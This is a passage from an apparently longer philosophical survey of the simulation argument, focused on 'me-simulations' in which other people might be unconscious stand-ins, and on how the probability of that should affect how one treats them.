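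Bostrom's two-case reply therefore supports the threshold less well than it supports the simulation argument. If you are unsimulated, you can trust the figure of 100 billion people. If you are in a me-simulation, you can trust it only if the simulators copied the relevant facts from their own world. They might well do so when simulating a real person from their past, since they would presumably want the subject to have that person's beliefs, but they would have less reason to do so for an invented character. Birch accepts that selective scepticism could be reasonable if real and simulated people had equally accurate evidence about the limits of computation, but he sees no reason to think that they do.

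Thomas avoids some of this difficulty by relying on your evidence only where it is sound. He asks you to suppose that you are not simulated, and then to estimate how many simulated people in your reference class there are for each unsimulated one. He assumes a principle that matches your credence to frequencies within the class, and proves that your odds of being simulated are at least the expected ratio if the rest of your evidence is irrelevant. In his example, there is a 10% chance of 100 simulated people for each unsimulated one and a 90% chance of none. The expected ratio is 10, so the odds are at least 10 to 1.

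You can apply the same reasoning to me-simulations. Suppose you think that, if you are unsimulated, future simulators have a 1 in 1,000 chance of running a million me-simulations of you. The expected number is 1,000, so the odds that you are in one, rather than unsimulated, are at least 1,000 to 1. For most people the expected number may be far below one, in which case the result gives them little reason to think they are in a me-simulation. Someone who finds the conclusion incredible can also lower their estimate, deciding that if they are unsimulated, nobody will ever run so many simulations of them.

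Thomas worries most about what counts as evidence. An unsimulated person can perhaps know that the universe is more than 10 billion years old and mostly lifeless, which is probably not true of most simulated worlds. If such knowledge counts as evidence, it favors being unsimulated. The problem is worse for me-simulations, because an unsimulated person can perhaps also know that their friends have minds as full as their own, which no subject of a me-simulation could know. Thomas tentatively replies that you may not be able to know these things if appearances already make it very likely that you are simulated. But this reply casts doubt on your friends' minds only if appearances make it likely that you are in a me-simulation in particular, and for most people they do not.

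## Could other people be unconscious stand-ins, and would that change how to treat them?

Simulators can run more me-simulations if convincing shadow-people need much less computing power than full minds. But how a shadow-person behaves, how much computing power it needs and whether it has experiences are separate matters. It might have feelings even if it needs little computing power, or lack them even if it needs as much as a human brain.

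### Where your memories of other people come from

In his 2024 reply to Schwitzgebel, Chalmers argues that small simulations would be hard to build because people have detailed memories of those they care about, along with photographs and messages. Even if these are fake, something has to generate them. The obvious way is to simulate the people themselves, but then the simulation is no longer small. Simulators might use stock images, actors or faked video instead, but Chalmers doubts that these could produce the vivid memories people have of their families and close friends.

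In Chalmers's example, only New York is simulated, and Chalmers, who lives there, remembers a long video call yesterday with Schwitzgebel in California. Chalmers's half of the conversation really happened, but something had to supply the other half. A crude model would be easy to detect, so Chalmers thinks it would take something close to a full simulation of Schwitzgebel. The same is true of most people with whom any New Yorker remembers a rich interaction. Those people will talk about others they know, some of whom will also appear on video, and the simulators will soon be simulating billions of people.

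Chalmers considers a tiered design that would take less computing power. Simulators could model your family and close friends in detail, their friends in less detail, and everyone further out as stock images and statistics. But he finds it unclear how a fully simulated relative would interact with a sketchily simulated friend. He concludes that there is no natural stopping point between a tiny simulation, lasting perhaps a few minutes, and a simulation of most of the Earth. An isolated population in an earlier century might have been easier to simulate alone.

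Tomasik makes a similar argument in his Center on Long-Term Risk essay. He thinks simulators would probably have to simulate at least your friends and family, whose behavior would be more believable if they also dealt with fully simulated people. It might be easiest to simulate the whole world. The same reasoning applies to earlier generations, because your parents' memories are realistic only if they once dealt with realistic people, whose own memories raise the same problem. Tomasik suggests that the level of detail might fall gradually with distance in time, so that Julius Caesar never substantially existed in most simulations of the present. Or simulators might simulate Caesar's time in detail once and run many later histories from it. Tomasik guesses that most simulations that need high accuracy include everyone alive at a given time, but not necessarily everyone who lived before.

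### Who has to be fooled

Chalmers's example concerns a city of fully simulated people, all of whom must find their acquaintances convincing, whereas a me-simulation has to convince only one person. If your sister has a full mind, she will notice if her friends are mere sketches, but if she is a shadow-person, she only has to talk about them in a way that satisfies you. Until you meet them, her friends may need little more than names and a few consistent stories.

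The difficulty is accounting for what other people do between meetings. A friend you have not seen for a month has to be able to tell you about that month. Unless a program can invent a convincing account when you ask, simulators must run the friend all month, along with everyone the friend met.

A calculation that neither Chalmers nor Tomasik makes shows how much depends on this. Suppose that everyone has 150 acquaintances, with no overlap, and that simulators give each of a person's acquaintances a fraction r of the computing power they give that person. Together, your acquaintances then need 150r times as much computing power as you do, their acquaintances need (150r)² times as much, and so on outward. If r is 1/300, these multiples are a half, a quarter, an eighth and so on, and everyone else on Earth together needs less computing power than you do. If r is 1/10, the multiples are 15,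 225, 3,375 and so on, and eight billion people need about 130,000 times as much as you do. Me-simulations would then need about 99.999% of the simulators' computing power to hold half of all simulated people.

The calculation supports Chalmers to some extent, since a modest change in r is enough to turn a me-simulation that needs very little computing power into one that needs a great deal. But it also shows that there could be a stopping point, if people you know only by report need very little detail. His argument is therefore stronger against a simulated city than against a me-simulation.

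### Invented details and rewritten memories

Schwitzgebel thinks simulators could fake what lies beyond the edges of a small simulation. In his example of a single city, a false screen hides the edge, and the news from elsewhere is invented. Anyone who leaves the city ceases to exist and later reappears with false memories of having been away. As Chalmers points out, Schwitzgebel does not explain how simulators would produce these memories. But he says the simulation need not be perfect, because simulators could repair inconsistencies after people noticed them and then rewrite those people's memories.

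Chalmers had also argued in *Reality+* that a global simulation is simpler than a local one, because simulators can set a few laws of nature and let everything unfold. Schwitzgebel answers that having simple laws is only one kind of simplicity, and that a planet has far more people, objects and events than a city. He doubts that anyone can say with confidence whether simulating a whole planet for the sake of one city is easier than faking the city's surroundings.

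In his FAQ, Bostrom also points out that some computer games already generate parts of their world only when a player goes there, and says simulators could do this far better. Because the observers' brains are part of the simulation, simulators could also read their mental states and anticipate where they were about to look. If someone noticed a mistake, the simulators could edit that person's brain or rerun the simulation from an earlier point. Bostrom adds that human brains already produce dreams that seem real despite being full of anomalies. But dreams may convince us partly because we examine them so little. If so, they are better evidence that simulators could dull a person's critical judgment than that they could build stand-ins able to withstand scrutiny.

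Chalmers treats changes to people's memories, perceptions or reasoning as "mind control" and sets them aside because they raise a separate sceptical problem, which is especially hard to answer. Descartes's demon might interfere with your reasoning so that you doubt even that two plus three is five. An unsimulated brain could suffer the same interference, so Chalmers attributes the problem to mind control rather than to simulation. He grants that simulation is an especially natural way to carry out mind control, since code may be easier to manipulate than brains.

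This is a reasonable way to classify sceptical problems, but it doesn't make small simulations less likely. Anyone estimating the number of me-simulations has to include those in which simulators occasionally delete the memory of a glitch. Deleting such a memory is also much less drastic than corrupting someone's arithmetic. But deletion solves only part of the problem, because simulators who erase an unconvincing phone call with your mother may still need a convincing one to replace it.

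Chalmers considers using large language models and their successors as stand-ins. Schwitzgebel has built a simulation of the philosopher Daniel Dennett that some people could not tell from the original, although the test used only short texts in special contexts. Chalmers accepts that a full version, with voice and video, might eventually be possible. But he says such a system would itself be a high-grade simulation, even if it simulated behavior more directly than it simulated a brain, so simulators would still have to do extensive simulation. He may be right, but this leaves open how much computing power they would need. A program that predicts what a person will say might need far less than a model of that person's brain, and one program could stand in for many people.

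Neither philosopher is confident that we are in a small simulation. Chalmers thinks that if we are simulated, there is at least a 10% chance that the simulation is small. Schwitzgebel calls this chance "substantial" and suggests 10%, 50% or 90% as possible figures. They differ more about whether we are simulated at all. Schwitzgebel puts the chance at about 0.1% to 1%, and quotes Chalmers's estimate in *Reality+* of "at least 25 percent or so". Multiplying these figures gives Chalmers a credence of at least 2.5% that he is in a small simulation, and Schwitzgebel less than 1%. Chalmers's credence is higher even though he thinks small simulations are harder to build than Schwitzgebel does. Their credence in a me-simulation must be lower still, because small simulations also include cities full of conscious people.

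### Could a convincing person lack experience?

If humanlike behavior requires consciousness, any shadow-person who convinces you is conscious, at least while you are together, so a simulation that contains your friends has more than one mind in it. If humanlike behavior is possible without consciousness, me-simulations in the strict sense are possible too, but you can no longer infer from how your friends behave that they have experiences.

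There may also be a middle case, in which one program plays everybody you meet, as an actor plays different parts. The program might be conscious without having the feelings it portrays. It may experience something when it plays a grieving neighbor, but not necessarily grief.

The philosopher Grace Helton argues that the possibility of unconscious companions should trouble anyone who takes simulations seriously. Chalmers summarizes her argument and replies to it in *The Simulation Hypothesis* (2024). He had claimed in *Reality+* that the tables in a simulation are real tables, because a table is defined by its structure and a good simulation has the same structure. Helton answers that this reasoning does not work for minds. She also thinks that simulators might build many "solipsistic" simulations, in which the other people only appear to have minds, because these could be more efficient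 or more ethical to run. She uses a version of the simulation argument to conclude that we should give significant credence to being in one.

Simulators could plausibly have an ethical motive for using unconscious stand-ins, since they could study or re-enact a war without creating millions of people to suffer in it. But they would need to be confident that the stand-ins felt nothing. They might also object to creating the one full mind, who would live among stand-ins that could not return affection.

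Chalmers agrees that the problem of other conscious minds is serious. He does not think consciousness can be defined by what a system does, so he cannot exclude unconscious companions by reasoning alone. His reply depends on what kind of companion is meant:

- A functional duplicate has the same internal organization as a human being. Chalmers thinks the laws of nature probably guarantee that it would be conscious, though he is not certain.
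- A behavioral duplicate acts like a human being but may work quite differently inside, perhaps along the lines of a sophisticated language model. He says that unconscious duplicates of this kind are not obviously possible, but are hard to rule out.
- Helton's "faux-folk" behave normally but lack mental states of every kind, including unconscious beliefs and desires. Chalmers doubts that they could exist in practice.

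The clearest example of a faux-person is Blockhead, a machine imagined by the philosopher Ned Block, which looks up a stored reply for every possible conversation. Chalmers points out that the number of possible conversations grows too fast for anyone to build such a machine. With only 1,000 possible remarks at each turn, there are 10⁶⁰ conversations of 20 turns.

He also mentions the GPT language models, and says in 2024 that those of the time still fell short of fully humanlike behavior. He adds that it is unclear what mental states such systems would have even if their behavior became fully humanlike.

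Functional duplicates need as much computing power as full minds, so simulators who want to save computing power would have to use behavioral duplicates that work more simply than a brain does. These are also the stand-ins whose consciousness is most doubtful, so the me-simulations that need the least computing power may be the most likely to have only one mind. In the FAQ, Bostrom suggests stored statistical patterns as one way to generate unconscious extras, but he does not argue there that the extras would lack experience. He refers readers to his book *Deep Utopia* (2024) for a discussion of the technology and metaphysics of non-player characters, the computer-controlled figures in games.

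Chalmers thinks you have some reason to believe that other people are conscious, because you can infer from your own case which physical processes go with consciousness and apply that to them. This helps if other people have brains like yours, but much less in a me-simulation, where a shadow-person might have only the appearance of a brain, generated when a surgeon looks inside the skull.

His main reply to Helton is therefore the head-count argument that a few simulations full of conscious people would contain more minds than a great many solipsistic ones. This makes it less likely that your friends are unconscious, but does not rule it out.

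Helton also argues that life in a solipsistic simulation would be very bad, because many people value knowing others, and being known by them, far more than other kinds of knowledge. Chalmers agrees that it would be bad, but he thinks the terrible part would be other people's lack of minds. If they did have minds and you merely lacked good grounds for believing it, you would, in his view, be only a little worse off than if you knew. He adds that some people, such as gardeners, mathematicians and explorers, may get much of the value in their lives from things other than company.

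### How to treat people who may be stand-ins

In a 2001 passage that Tomasik quotes, Hanson wrote that if you lived in a small simulation, your motives to save for retirement or give to poor people in Ethiopia "might be muted" once you realized that you would never retire and that Ethiopia did not exist. He also argued that if few simulations last through all of human history, you should care less about the future and live more for today. The point about retirement applies to short simulations, but a me-simulation lasts a lifetime, so its subject would still need a pension. The point about Ethiopia does apply to me-simulations, since simulators would have little reason to simulate distant people whom the subject never meets.

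Tomasik asks whether you should be more selfish because other people, especially distant ones, may not exist, and answers "Maybe slightly." He suggests that simulations of a few people in a limited area may be the first good reason to give slightly more moral weight to people who are near you or whom you can observe. He stops at "slightly" because he expects few simulators to copy only you, so most of your copies may well live among other real people. He also doesn't think the rich and powerful should be more selfish, despite their extra copies, since they can also do more good with less personal sacrifice.

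Bostrom advises that, to a first approximation, people in a simulation should do what they would do outside one, which includes getting enough sleep and being kind to other people and animals. He says that Hanson's considerations may be sound but are weak, and that other considerations partly outweigh them.

Suppose helping someone would do them an amount of good B at a loss to you of C, and you think the probability that they have no experience, or do not exist at all, is p. The expected good is (1 − p) × B, which outweighs your loss if it is greater than C. Take p to be 2.5%, the lowest figure that Chalmers's estimates give for being in a small simulation, and assume that no distant stranger exists in any such simulation. An act that would spare a stranger 1,000 days of pain then spares them an expected 975. That reduction might decide between two charities that are otherwise almost equal,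 but it could not justify ignoring the stranger. If the good you could do is 100 times your loss, p would have to be above 99% for the loss to outweigh the expected good.

A much higher credence would make more difference, but less for people you meet than for people you don't. Suppose you are 90% confident that you are in a me-simulation, and think there is an even chance that its shadow-people have experiences while you are with them. The probability that the person in front of you can feel pain is then 10% plus half of 90%, or 55%. Simulators who run shadow-people only when needed would also run them in most detail when you deal with them directly, which is usually when you could hurt them. For a stranger they would never run, the probability is only 10%. Even then, helping the stranger would be worthwhile if the benefit to them, supposing they are conscious, were more than ten times what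 you gave up.
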